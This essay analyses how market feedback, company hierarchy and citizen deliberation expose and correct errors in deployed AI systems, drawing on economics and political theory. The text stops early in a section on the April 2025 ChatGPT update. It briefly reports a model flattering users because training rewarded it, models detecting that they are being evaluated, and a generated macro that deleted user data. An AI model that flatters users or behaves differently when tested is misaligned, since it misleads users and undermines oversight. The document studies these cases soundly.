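# Deliberation, markets and hierarchy as ways of correcting AI developers' errors

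## What counts as an error in deployed AI behaviour, and the steps of correcting one

AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic train large language models and offer them to the public in products such as ChatGPT and Claude. A *behaviour error* occurs when a deployed AI system acts in a way that its developer did not intend, or that the developer intended but should not have. The term also covers a developer's mistaken rules for responding to what people do with the system.

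Three mechanisms can expose such errors and get them corrected. *Market feedback* is the information and pressure a developer gets from users' and customers' choices, ratings, complaints and departures. *Internal hierarchy* is the chain of staff, reviewers and executives within the company who report problems and decide what to do about them. *Public deliberation* is a process in which members of the public, usually chosen by lot, study a question, discuss it and give a considered judgment. How well each mechanism works depends a good deal on where the error came from, and so on how a model comes to behave as it does.

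### How a developer sets a model's behaviour

A language model starts out as a base model, which has learned to continue text from a very large body of writing. Post-training turns it into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the procedure for ChatGPT. Engineers first fine-tune the base model on a broad set of ideal responses, some from people and some from existing models. Reinforcement learning follows: the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that highly rated responses become more likely. The signals cover such things as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and each has a weight. In simplified form, the total reward for a response *y* to a prompt *x* is

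R(x, y) = w₁r₁(x, y) + w₂r₂(x, y) + … + wₙrₙ(x, y)

where each *r* is one signal and each *w* its weight. The developer chooses the signals and the weights, and the behaviour follows from them only indirectly. If a signal happens to favour something that nobody had in mind, training strengthens it all the same.

The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that the developer places ahead of the user's conversation. Changing it is the quickest way to alter a model's behaviour because it requires no retraining, and even one line can affect performance. In April 2026 Anthropic added a line telling Claude Code, its programming tool, to write no more than 25 words between actions. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, one test in a wider set then showed a 3% drop in performance, and the company removed the line.

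Developers also write behaviour specifications, which are statements of how their models should behave. OpenAI has its Model Spec, and Anthropic has a "constitution" for Claude. Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) reported that Anthropic updated the constitution in January 2026. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules, which users cannot override, from defaults such as tone, which they can. OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec to describe behaviour it is aiming for up to three months ahead, so some differences between the document and how its models currently behave are normal.

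Filters and monitoring software around the model can block an output that looks like malware or flag an account for human review. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), which proposes a framework for handling incidents with the most capable models, lists output filters alongside blunter tools, such as blocking individual users, capping the number of requests and taking the model off the market.

### Three kinds of error

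An error can lie in the model's behaviour, in the developer's aim, or in the developer's rules for acting on what it learns from the model's use.

- A *departure* is behaviour that the developer did not intend. ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, because training had unintentionally rewarded metaphors with creatures, as OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains.
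- A *mistaken aim* is behaviour that the developer intended and should not have. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code to make it faster, a change that worked as designed and that Anthropic later called "the wrong tradeoff".
- A *mistaken response rule* is a bad company policy for acting on what use of the system reveals. OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user in June 2025 without alerting the police, because OpenAI saw no planning that met its threshold for a referral, and eight months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026), police alleged that she had killed eight people in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge.

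The behaviour specification is the natural test for departures. OpenAI argues that a public target helps people tell whether a behaviour is "a bug or a feature", and it gives several reasons why its models miss the target. Training may lag behind a new version of the specification or accidentally teach something contrary to it. No training covers every situation that real users create. A model may also give the right answers in training for reasons that lead to wrong ones elsewhere. The ChatGPT update of April 2025 was a departure by this test. It made the model sycophantic, meaning that it tended to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests, and the Model Spec already discouraged this.

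When the aim itself is mistaken, so that the specification asks for the wrong thing, a model that follows it exactly will still score perfectly on an evaluation of compliance. To recognise the error, someone has to judge the specification by another standard, such as their own experience with the product, professional knowledge or a moral judgment. When a response rule is mistaken, the model may be working properly and the employees who reviewed the account may have applied the rule correctly, so the rule is what needs to change. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* now sets out flexible criteria for police referrals, which allow for a user who never states a target, a means or a time.

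It is not always clear in advance whether an error is a departure from the developer's aim or a mistake in the aim itself. When OpenAI finds that training has produced behaviour at odds with the Model Spec, it changes either the behaviour or the Spec. If it changes the Spec, it has in effect decided that the error was in the Spec rather than in the model's behaviour.

### Five steps

Every correction requires five steps. Someone notices the error, the information reaches a person who can act, that person decides, the company makes the change, and someone checks that it worked. *Deployment Corrections* divides the work into preparation, monitoring, execution and follow-up, which suits a security team planning for emergencies. Treating noticing, reporting and deciding as separate steps helps when comparing mechanisms, because different people often do them and a correction can fail between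 any two.

The goblins are a convenient example because little was at stake. In November 2025, users complained that the new model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to look into its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the investigation. Their prevalence "did not look especially alarming", and the habit persisted until GPT-5.4, when users and staff saw a much larger rise. This time analysts found that the optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The reward signal for that personality scored outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, and the habit had spread to conversations without the Nerdy setting. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered the training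 data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause. Employees who tested it saw the goblins again, and OpenAI added an instruction against them to the prompt of Codex, its programming tool.

The correction of more serious errors can stall at the same steps. Errors are hard to notice partly because tests before release take place in controlled settings. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a study for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, add that a model can respond differently to the same input on different occasions, and that some models have detected that they were being evaluated. Users see more of the real range of behaviour, though they do not always recognise a fault. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, used AI "judges" to search past ChatGPT conversations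 for signs that a user's mood had worsened, and then to assess whether the model had contributed. Such conversations were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec. One user reported that a spreadsheet macro from ChatGPT had deleted whole rows of data. In other conversations, the user seemed unable to notice the fault.

Participants at the workshops that Rao and colleagues drew on said it was unclear where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw, and what the plan was once monitoring had detected an anomaly.

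How long the change itself takes depends on what has to change. Developers can edit a prompt quickly. A *rollback*, which withdraws an update or a rule and restores the earlier version, took OpenAI about 24 hours in April 2025. A habit that has entered the training data may last until the next model or, as with the goblins, the one after.

### Who notices and who decides

The mechanisms differ in who takes each step.

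| Step | Market feedback | Internal hierarchy | Public deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Users and customers | Staff, testers and reviewers | Panel members, after hearing evidence |
| Reaching someone who can act | Ratings, complaints, cancellations | Reports and escalation to managers | Recommendations or poll results |
| Deciding | Executives, under commercial pressure | Managers or executives | The company or government that receives the advice, unless the panel has binding power |
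| Making the change | The developer's staff | The developer's staff | The developer's staff |
| Checking | Users, who stop complaining or do not | Staff, through tests and monitoring | Panel members or organisers, if they meet again |

*Escalation* here means passing a concern to people with more authority, inside the company or outside it. The row on deciding deserves the most attention. Angry customers and citizens' panels can change what executives know and the consequences they face for doing nothing, but customers cannot withdraw an update themselves, and panels usually can't either.

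Real cases usually mix the mechanisms. Anthropic lowered the reasoning setting in Claude Code after users complained that the program seemed to freeze and its own tests suggested that the loss of quality would be slight. Users then complained that the tool felt less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the decision. Market feedback helped to cause this error and also exposed it, while the hierarchy made both decisions. Changes to OpenAI's Model Spec also involve several mechanisms. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, a group from across the company approves the final text, and the proposals draw on public criticism, internal testing and what OpenAI describes as efforts to gather democratic input. In mixed cases, asking which step would have failed without a given mechanism is more useful than crediting the whole correction to one of them. For Claude Code, Anthropic said that users who sent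 feedback or posted reproducible examples had ultimately made the repairs possible.

### Correction lag, missed errors and false alarms

*Correction lag* is the time from an error's first appearance to its repair. It is the total time taken to notice the error, report it, decide what to do and make the change. The lag can be calculated unusually exactly for three errors in Claude Code, because Anthropic's account dates them. The lower reasoning setting lasted 34 days, from March 4 to April 7. For 15 days, from March 26 to April 10, a bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning from sessions that had once been idle for over an hour. The 25-word limit lasted four days.

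Lag is measured from when the error appears, even if nobody knows about it yet, and much of it can pass before anyone is sure there is an error. Anthropic began to investigate complaints in early March but at first found them hard to distinguish from the normal variation in user feedback. The deletion bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several layers of testing, and finding its cause took over a week. Lag also doesn't measure severity. Four days of dangerous medical advice would be far worse than four months of talk about goblins, so any estimate of harm has to include how many people encountered the error and how it affected them.

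Acting faster reduces accuracy, which the other two measures capture. A *missed error* means approving something harmful, and a *false alarm* means blocking or withdrawing something sound. A reviewer who demands less evidence before stopping a release will miss fewer errors but raise more false alarms. *Deployment Corrections* describes the same trade-off in setting automatic alerts. Sheahan measured it for the AI judges through *recall*, the share of real problems that a judge finds, and *precision*, the share of its flags that are real problems. More capable models did better on a score that combines the two.

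When harmful updates are rare, a cautious review can stop many more sound updates than harmful ones. Suppose that one update in a hundred is harmful, and that a review stops 90% of the harmful updates and 5% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 updates, it will stop nine harmful ones and about 50 sound ones, so about 85% of its interventions will be false alarms. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm the nine would have done and how much harm results from delaying the 50. Missed errors are also easier to learn about than false alarms, because users encounter missed errors, while an update that is never released can't be shown to be harmless in use.

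### Why recorded cases are a biased sample

Errors that nobody notices leave no record, and neither do many that someone notices. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters between a harm and its entry in a public database. The harm must be detectable, someone must recognise it as an AI failure, a record must survive, the record must reach someone who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definition of an incident. If each filter let through half of the cases that reached it, one in 64 would enter the database.

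Mengesha and colleagues' worked example suggests that the real losses can be far greater. They asked how many conversations in the United States involved a chatbot that encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm. For 2025, the AI Incident Database, which relies mainly on news reports, held 12 matching entries, only six of which concerned individual people. Mengesha and colleagues estimated about 4 million conversations. They started from OpenAI's figure that around 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and assumed that other chatbots resemble ChatGPT in both their users and their answers. That is a large assumption, but the estimate could be much too high and still exceed the database's count.

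Some kinds of error are also more likely to be recorded than others. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that dependency and subtle persuasion rarely produce a single event that anyone could report. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) finds that reliance on the media over-represents large, English-speaking companies. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that companies' own figures depend on how much they spend on detection, so a developer that looks harder may appear to have more problems.

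Corrections are less well documented than harms. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that 48 of the 962 incidents then in the AI Incident Database had a tagged response, such as an acknowledgement from the company responsible. The true rate of correction is surely higher, because the editors began tagging responses only in 2023 and a company can repair a fault without announcing it. Detailed accounts of who noticed what, and when, come largely from developers that chose to publish them, often after users had complained in public. Market feedback is therefore overrepresented in the evidence. An error that an employee caught before release, or that executives knew about and left alone, is much less likely to be on record.

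## What theory and experiments predict about markets, hierarchies and deliberation

Recorded corrections over-represent errors that users complained about in public, so counting cases cannot show which mechanism works best. Economists, political scientists and philosophers have studied markets, hierarchies and deliberation for decades, and their models and experiments provide another kind of evidence, though almost none of it concerns AI. The assumptions behind this work are the most useful part, because one can often check whether a developer and its users satisfy them.

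### Prices, departures and complaints

The best-known argument that markets make good use of information is in Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), which opposed central economic planning. Hayek argued that much of the knowledge an economy depends on concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper knows which steamers sail half-empty, and a manager knows which machine stands idle. A planning office cannot collect such knowledge in statistics, because statistics lump together items that differ in ways that may matter for the decision. Prices let people respond to this knowledge without having it themselves. If a source of tin disappears, the people who know about it look for tin elsewhere, the price rises, and users of tin everywhere economise or switch to substitutes, though hardly any of them know the cause or need to.

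A chatbot's users have the kind of dispersed knowledge Hayek described. A bookkeeper can see that a formula is wrong for her ledger, although no tester at the company has seen a ledger like it. But the price of a subscription does not fall when the answers get worse, and many people pay nothing. Hayek noted that when prices are rigid, much of the pressure works through the other terms of the deal. For a chatbot, most of the pressure to correct errors has to come from ratings, complaints and cancellations.

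A buyer of tin can respond correctly to a shortage without knowing its cause, but a developer needs to know why subscriptions fell. From the fall alone, it can learn that something is wrong, but not whether the cause is the reward signals, the system prompt or a rival's better offer. Sales also reflect only what customers notice and care about, which leaves out harm to other people and harm that customers enjoy. Finding out why a training signal rewards flattery takes scientific knowledge, and Hayek conceded that a body of well-chosen experts may have the best command of such knowledge, though someone still has to choose them.

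In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways customers can put pressure on a firm. They can leave, which he called *exit*, or stay and complain, which he called *voice*. Exit usually takes less effort than voice, but it conveys little information, whereas a complaint can include a diagnosis. Economists had tended to assume that customers who stayed were just putting up with the product. As *Taking Voice Seriously* recounts, Hirschman replied that buyers worried about dangerous cars could also join together and press manufacturers to build safer ones.

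Exit and voice can work against each other. Nigeria's railways puzzled Hirschman because they stayed inefficient even though lorries competed with them for long-distance freight. He concluded that the lorries had made matters worse. The customers who cared most about good service, and would have fought hardest for it, were the first to switch to road transport. The railway could survive without their money because the state covered its deficits, and nobody with much at stake remained to complain. The same could happen to an AI developer. Suppose that 50 of a product's 1,000 customers would notice a subtle error and describe it well. If 40 of them move to a rival, the developer loses 4% of its customers but 80% of the people who would have reported the error well.

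Hirschman also thought that exit works best when a firm has both alert and inert customers. Alert customers warn the firm of a fault by leaving, and inert ones keep it in business long enough to fix the problem. Exit achieves little when every firm has the same fault, because each loses unhappy customers to its rivals and gains theirs in return. Chatbots may well share faults, because developers train them in similar ways and many compete for the approval of the same users.

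*Exit, Tweets and Loyalty* (Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman, 2017) models voice as an informal bargain, in which customers complain because they expect the firm to respond, and the firm responds to keep their business. The model predicts more voice in concentrated markets, where a customer's future business is worth more to the firm. In tweets to large American airlines, the paper found that complaints rose as punctuality worsened, and rose more where the airline operated a large share of the flights. So a developer with few rivals may hear more complaints, although its customers have less power to punish it. Hirschman, reflecting later on *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, decided that he had underrated voice by treating it only as a cost, because some people value taking part in a protest for its own sake.

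### Reviewers in series and in parallel

The staff who review an update before release can each make mistakes. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, asked how the arrangement of fallible reviewers affects the errors of the organisation as a whole. In their model each reviewer approves a project with some probability, *p*, which is higher for better projects. In a *hierarchy* the reviewers stand in series, and a project goes ahead only if all of them approve. In a *polyarchy* they stand in parallel, so a project that one reviewer rejects gets another chance with the next. If *n* reviewers judge independently, the probability of approval is

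pⁿ in series, and 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ in parallel.

Suppose that each reviewer approves sound updates with probability 0.8 and harmful ones with probability 0.3.

| Arrangement | Approves a sound update | Approves a harmful update |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Two, both must agree | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| Two, either one suffices | 0.96 | 0.51 |
| Five, all must agree | 0.33 | 0.002 |
| Five, any one suffices | 0.9997 | 0.83 |

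Requiring two approvals cuts the share of harmful updates that are approved from 30% to 9%, but raises the share of sound updates that are rejected from 20% to 36%. Letting either reviewer approve an update has the opposite effect, and neither rule makes the individual reviewers more accurate.

The choice between them depends on what to do when reviewers disagree, because the two arrangements treat an update differently only in that case. Two reviewers disagree about 32% of sound updates and 42% of harmful ones. In the 1985 version of Sah and Stiglitz's paper, the parallel arrangement does better if

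α z₁ p₁(1 − p₁) > (1 − α) z₂ p₂(1 − p₂)

where α is the share of updates that are sound, *z₁* is the gain from a sound one, *z₂* is the loss from a harmful one, and *p₁* and *p₂* are a reviewer's chances of approving each. With the numbers above and equal stakes, the parallel arrangement wins if more than about 57% of updates are sound. If only one update in a hundred is harmful, requiring both approvals is worthwhile only when a harmful update does more than about 75 times as much damage as a sound one does good. That would be a strange thing to believe about a change of tone. It is quite believable about a change in how a model answers people in a mental health crisis.

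Competing developers resemble reviewers working in parallel, because each can release what it likes. If one company decides that a flattering style of answer is harmful, another may still launch it. Sah and Stiglitz note that real market economies combine parallel review with hierarchy, because large firms compete with each other but each works much like a hierarchy inside. This combination can be better than either structure alone. If two developers each require two approvals, the probability that at least one of them releases an idea is 0.87 for a sound idea and 0.17 for a harmful one. Both figures are better than a single reviewer's. With five such developers, the probabilities rise to 0.99 and 0.38, so one company's careful review protects the public less as the number of companies grows. The analogy is loose, since rivals do not review identical updates and a bad release by one of them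 reaches only its own users.

Reviewers may also adjust their standards to the structure they work in. In Sah and Stiglitz's model, when firms and bureaus set their own thresholds, competing firms are stricter than bureaus in a hierarchy. A firm knows that nobody will recheck its decision and that rivals have already rejected some of the ideas it sees, whereas a bureau can rely on the other bureau to catch its mistakes. This result supports competition and suggests that adding a second layer of launch review could make the first layer careless. But the firms in the model bear the full cost of their bad projects. If most of the harm from a chatbot falls on its users or on strangers, its developer has less reason to be strict.

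The effect of a voting rule reverses when the default changes. Before a release, an update goes out only if reviewers approve it, so requiring unanimity keeps harmful updates out. After a release, the update stays unless someone withdraws it. If two managers must agree on a rollback, and each independently recognises a harmful update with probability 0.7, they will withdraw it only 49% of the time. It stays in place the other 51% of the time, which is also how often two equally accurate reviewers would release a harmful update if either one could approve it. Sah and Stiglitz prove this equivalence in general, ignoring the costs of coordination. A company that wants to be equally cautious before and after launch needs many people who can each block a release and many who can each order a rollback.

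*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) extended the analysis to committees of any size that require any number of votes. *Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance* (Csaszar, 2012) was the first large test, using 609 American mutual funds that made 153,457 decisions to buy shares between late 2004 and early 2007. Csaszar classified 233 funds as centralised, meaning that the managers had to agree, and 52 as decentralised, meaning that each manager could buy independently. The other 324 each had a single manager. A fund made an error of commission when it bought a share that then did worse than the average of those it might have bought, and an error of omission when it passed over one that did better. To make the funds comparable, Csaszar measured each one's errors against those of 100,000 random portfolios drawn from the same shares.

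The results matched the predictions. Decentralised funds bought about 26 different shares a quarter, against 16 for centralised funds. They made fewer omissions and more bad purchases, each by roughly 0.15 standard deviations. But structure alone explained less than 1% of the variation in either error, and the three types of fund had about the same total error when Csaszar added the two together. *The Leadership Effect*, a later paper by Patel, Sarkissian and Xia, suggests that structure matters more. It found that egalitarian teams earned higher annual returns, according to Institutional Investor's *Mutual Fund Teams That Are More Democratic Outperform Their Autocratic Peers*. Researchers could not randomly assign structures to funds in either study. Missing a dollar of gains also costs a fund as much as losing a dollar, whereas one kind of error in AI behaviour can do far more harm than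 the other.

The independence assumption is the one most likely to fail in a launch review. Reviewers may look at an A/B test, in which some users get the new version and others the old. If two reviewers look at the same test and it missed the problem, the second review adds almost nothing. If the two always agree, both arrangements give the same result as a single reviewer, 0.8 and 0.3.

### What subordinates tell their managers

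The reviewers in Sah and Stiglitz's model report honestly, but Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed why a rational employee might not. *Why Yes Men*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, explains the model simply. A manager wants to know some quantity, such as the best setting for a design, but has only a rough estimate. An employee can find out more by working hard. The manager cannot see that effort and may never learn the true answer, so can judge the employee's report only by comparing it with the manager's own estimate. The employee therefore benefits from guessing that estimate and shading the report towards it.

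The distortion in this model comes from trying to reward good work without an independent measure of it, not from vanity or cowardice. Prendergast concluded that firms may do better to avoid incentive pay altogether so that employees stay honest, and that the problem tends to move decisions to the top of the firm.

Hanson objected that the model implies managers should hide their opinions, while real managers of yes-men usually make theirs obvious. He suggested that managers' own superiors also judge them by whether everyone seems to agree. If so, the distortion could grow as a concern moves up several levels. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) reaches a related result with a model in which people avoid bad news because anticipating a bad future is unpleasant. Denial spreads when one person's denial makes everyone else's prospects worse, and in a hierarchy it tends to spread down from the leaders.

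Economists have disputed how serious the problem is. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, proved that the right contract can secure both effort and honest reports. Block (2001), in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"*, argued that firms full of yes-men lose money and tend to go bankrupt, so the real problem is in government. Block's argument requires that mistakes affect the firm's financial results. When users complain about a fault that an employee had predicted, executives learn that the employee was right and can reward candour. Executives don't learn this when users cannot see the fault or when users like it. Prendergast's model therefore suggests that staff reports are least reliable about the errors that market feedback also fails to reveal.

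### Majorities and shared errors

The oldest mathematical argument for trusting groups is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose that a question has a right answer, that *n* people vote on it, with *n* odd, and that each is right with probability *p*, independently of the rest. The probability that the majority is right is

P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to n

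where *C(n, k)* is the number of ways to choose *k* people out of *n*. If *p* is 0.55, then 101 voters give a correct majority about 84% of the time, and 1,001 voters more than 99.9% of the time. If *p* is 0.45, the figure for 101 voters is about 16%, and enlarging the group makes it worse.

The theorem applies equally to a million users pressing a thumbs-up button and to a citizens' panel. It gives no reason to trust either group when the typical member is more likely to be wrong than right, which may well be true of users rating a flattering answer.

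Shared errors limit a group's accuracy even when its average member is better than chance. Suppose that the available evidence points to the right answer on 80% of questions, where each voter is right with probability 0.6, and is misleading on the other 20%, where each is right with probability 0.4. A voter's average accuracy is then 0.56. If 101 voters had that accuracy on every question and erred independently, their majority would be correct about 89% of the time. With the shared evidence, it is correct about 79% of the time. Adding voters cannot raise this above 80%, because a larger group is more likely to reach the wrong answer on the misleading questions. A panel that hears one set of experts, or a launch team with one set of test results, faces this kind of limit.

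In Condorcet's model, voters do not talk to each other. Discussion can make each person better informed, but it also makes their votes less independent. If discussion raised each member's accuracy from 0.55 to 0.65 but left 101 people with only as much independent judgment as 11, their majority would be right about 85% of the time, barely better than before. Deliberation helps if the gain in accuracy outweighs the loss of independence, and only experiments can measure these two effects.

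In *The Epistemology of Democracy* (2006), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson doubted that the jury theorem captures what is valuable about democratic knowledge, and compared it with two alternatives. One is a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page that a diverse group of problem-solvers can outperform a group of the best individuals, because the best individuals tend to get stuck in the same places. The other is the American philosopher John Dewey's view of democracy as a kind of experiment, in which citizens with different experiences discuss a problem, adopt a policy, and revise it after seeing the results.

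Anderson preferred Dewey's model. She thought the jury theorem did not properly account for discussion or for differences in what people know, and that Hong and Page accounted for those differences but not for learning from results. Her main example came from Bina Agarwal's research on community forestry in South Asia. Groups made up mostly of men had closed forests to protect the trees. Women gathered the firewood and knew which restrictions their households could live with, but they had little say. Rules made without them were hard to enforce, and more votes from the same men would not have fixed that.

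Dewey's model is attractive for correcting AI behaviour because it includes the steps that come after a decision. It is also demanding, because a panel that meets once, gives its advice and disbands can't learn whether its advice worked, even if it satisfies Condorcet's conditions. Anderson's argument is about which model explains democracy's strengths, and she doesn't measure how accurate a Deweyan process is.

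### Discussion groups against prediction markets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts whose value depends on a fact that will become known. If a contract pays 100 when an event happens and nothing otherwise, a price of 70 amounts to a forecast that the event has a 70% chance of happening. Traders gain by correcting a wrong price, so these markets apply Hayek's idea directly to pooling opinions.

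Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, ran a laboratory contest between such markets and three forms of discussion. They recruited 227 students at the University of Pennsylvania and assigned them at random to 44 groups, 11 for each method, mostly of four to six people. Every group estimated ten percentages, such as the share of Americans aged 65 and over in 2000, given the share in 1900. The methods differed in how members exchanged information:

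- In ordinary meetings, the students talked freely and settled on a group answer.
- In nominal groups, they wrote down their own estimates, discussed them, and then gave final estimates privately. The median counted as the group's answer.
- In the Delphi method, they gave anonymous estimates and comments by computer, saw everyone else's, and estimated again. The median of the second round counted.
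- In the markets, they traded with play money, and the last price counted.

Students could earn more for accuracy. Eight experts, most of them experienced with prediction markets, forecast the outcome. Together they ranked Delphi first, followed by markets, nominal groups and meetings. None expected meetings to beat any of the other methods.

| Method | Mean error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
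| Delphi | 5.62 |
| Nominal groups | 5.92 |
| Prediction markets | 7.07 |
| Ordinary meetings | 7.21 |

Overall, the differences between the four methods were not statistically significant. On single questions, Delphi beat meetings twice and never lost to them, while markets lost to meetings three times and never beat them. Graefe and Armstrong also found that, of the structured methods, only Delphi was significantly better than a simple average of the members' first guesses. On this task at least, much of the benefit of consulting a group came from averaging.

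Graefe and Armstrong suspected that the markets did poorly because traders could not explain themselves. A price can move without anyone knowing why, and cancellations have the same weakness as a guide to AI errors. Participants also disliked the markets most and found them the hardest to use. The ranking is weak evidence, because 11 groups per method is a small sample and five students with play money are a very thin market. Still, *Prediction Markets versus Alternative Methods* reports a field experiment on long-term forecasts that also found markets and Delphi equally accurate, and concludes that markets seem most valuable when several members have valid information. Green, Armstrong and Graefe (2007) recommended both methods over ordinary meetings and thought that Delphi suited nearly any problem of forecasting, estimation or decision.

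The laboratory task of estimating percentages is much closer to judging departures from a specification than to judging mistaken aims. A company could run a market among its staff on whether an update will increase the share of answers that violate the Model Spec, provided that it later measured the share. No later fact settles whether a model should tell a grieving user that his plan is unwise, so a market on that question would have no basis for paying out.

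The experiment also left out hierarchy and dispersed knowledge. Graefe and Armstrong chose questions on which the students probably knew much the same things, and no student had authority over another. They expected meetings to do worse where rank matters, because junior members may keep quiet, and structured methods to help more where people know different things. Both conditions hold inside an AI company. If Graefe and Armstrong are right, an anonymous round of estimates before a launch meeting would be an easy improvement, though they did not test one in a company.

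### Do groups talk themselves into extremes?

The best-known case against relying on discussion is *Deliberating Groups versus Prediction Markets* (2006), in which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that people in groups often suppress what they know, either because they take the others' agreement as evidence that they are wrong or because they fear disapproval. As a result, groups repeat what everyone already knows and neglect what only one member knows. Garold Stasser and William Titus had shown this in 1985 by asking small groups of students to choose among candidates for student president. When every member had all the information, 83% of the groups chose the best candidate. When the researchers divided the information so that the groups had to pool it, fewer than a quarter did.

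Sunstein's other main charge was *group polarisation*, the tendency of a group to end up with a more extreme version of its members' initial view. David Schkade, Sunstein and Reid Hastie tested it in Colorado for *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007). They had about 60 people discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in small groups, with liberals meeting in Boulder and conservatives in Colorado Springs. After talking, the liberals were on the whole more liberal and the conservatives more conservative, both in their private answers and in their groups' verdicts. Opinions within each group had also become more alike.

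Defenders of deliberation replied that the Colorado groups lacked most features of a well-run process. James Fishkin, a political scientist, devised the *Deliberative Poll*, which surveys a representative sample of people before and after briefing and discussion, usually alongside a control group that does not deliberate. The participants are mixed, the briefing materials present competing arguments, moderators keep anyone from dominating, and people record their final views privately instead of negotiating a verdict. Fishkin and his colleagues found no regular movement towards the extremes under these conditions. Kim Strandberg, Staffan Himmelroos and Kimmo Grönlund later studied like-minded groups in a Finnish experiment, *Do Discussions in Like-Minded Groups Necessarily Lead to More Extreme Opinions?* (2019). Such groups polarised when they talked freely, but much less when they had a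 facilitator and discussion rules.

Hugo Mercier and Hélène Landemore argued in *Reasoning Is for Arguing* (2012) that people are good at finding reasons for what they already believe and fairly good at spotting faults in other people's reasons. Discussion therefore improves judgment when a group's members disagree and makes it worse when they don't.

These replies weaken Sunstein's case against panels chosen by lot, but they seem to me too strong if they imply that good design removes the danger. Organisers also choose the briefing materials, and a slanted briefing creates the kind of shared error that limits a Condorcet jury's accuracy. Sunstein's argument is stronger against meetings inside a company, where colleagues have chosen the same employer, know their managers' views and rarely have an outside moderator.

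### Who should choose the mechanism?

Each mechanism depends on conditions that often fail, so someone has to decide which one to use for a given problem and notice when it has stopped working. In *The Priority of Democracy* (2011), the political scientists Jack Knight and James Johnson proposed using democratic argument for this "second-order" task of choosing and monitoring institutions. They did not claim that voting or public debate is the best way to solve most problems. Markets may well be better at allocating goods, and courts at settling disputes.

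Knight and Johnson argued that democracy suits this task because it is *reflexive*: its participants can question its procedures as well as everything else. A market has no procedure for discussing whether a matter should be left to the market. Customers can leave, but they can't collectively ask whether leaving is doing any good. Executives can discuss such questions, but they have an interest in keeping decisions to themselves. In a democratic argument, people have to give reasons to others who disagree, and those who lose a vote can come back with evidence that the decision is failing. Knight and Johnson expected argument to clarify what people disagree about rather than produce consensus, so that a vote then settles a reasonably well-defined question.

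One objection is that the people who decide will know too little. In *Democracy and Political Ignorance* (2013), the legal scholar Ilya Somin pointed out that a single vote almost never changes an election, so voters have little reason to study the issues. People choosing a product or a place to live take more care because they live with the result themselves. A panel chosen by lot partly answers this objection, because each member has real influence over the outcome and time to learn. But the panel then depends on whoever selects its evidence, and most of the public takes no part.

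*Democracy, the Market, and the Logic of Social Choice* (Samuel DeCanio, 2014) raises a more basic objection. Customers can compare rival products that exist at the same time, whereas voters see only the policy their government adopted and have to imagine how the alternatives would have turned out. Argument may therefore be a poor way to learn which institution works best, and running several side by side may be better. Knight and Johnson could accept much of this, but someone would still have to set up the trial and decide what counts as success. For a chatbot, a company that counts returning users and a citizens' panel that worries about dependence could disagree about which version did better, even with the same results.

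Knight and Johnson's conditions may be the hardest to meet. They held that democratic argument can work only if people have a roughly equal opportunity to influence the result, which requires a fair distribution of money and education as well as formal rights. Few democracies come close. These conditions are even harder to meet for decisions about AI behaviour, because a developer's users live in many countries and have no common legislature, and the developer holds most of the evidence about what its models do. At present, the developer's executives usually decide which problems go to user ratings, internal review or a public panel. Knight and Johnson would call that a second-order decision made by a hierarchy, and the yes-man problem applies to it as much as to any launch decision.

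## How user ratings let a flattering ChatGPT update through, and how complaints removed it

In April 2025, users who had tried a new version of ChatGPT rated it well, but some of OpenAI's expert testers thought something was wrong with it. OpenAI trusted the ratings and released the version to everyone. After many complaints, it withdrew the version within five days of the release. Market feedback therefore helped cause the error and later corrected it.

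### The channels from users to a developer

Users can give a developer feedback by rating an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or by choosing the better of two answers to the same prompt. Usage and retention figures also show how often people open the product and whether they return the next day or week. A/B tests draw on all of these measures. Users with more to say can write to the company or complain in public.

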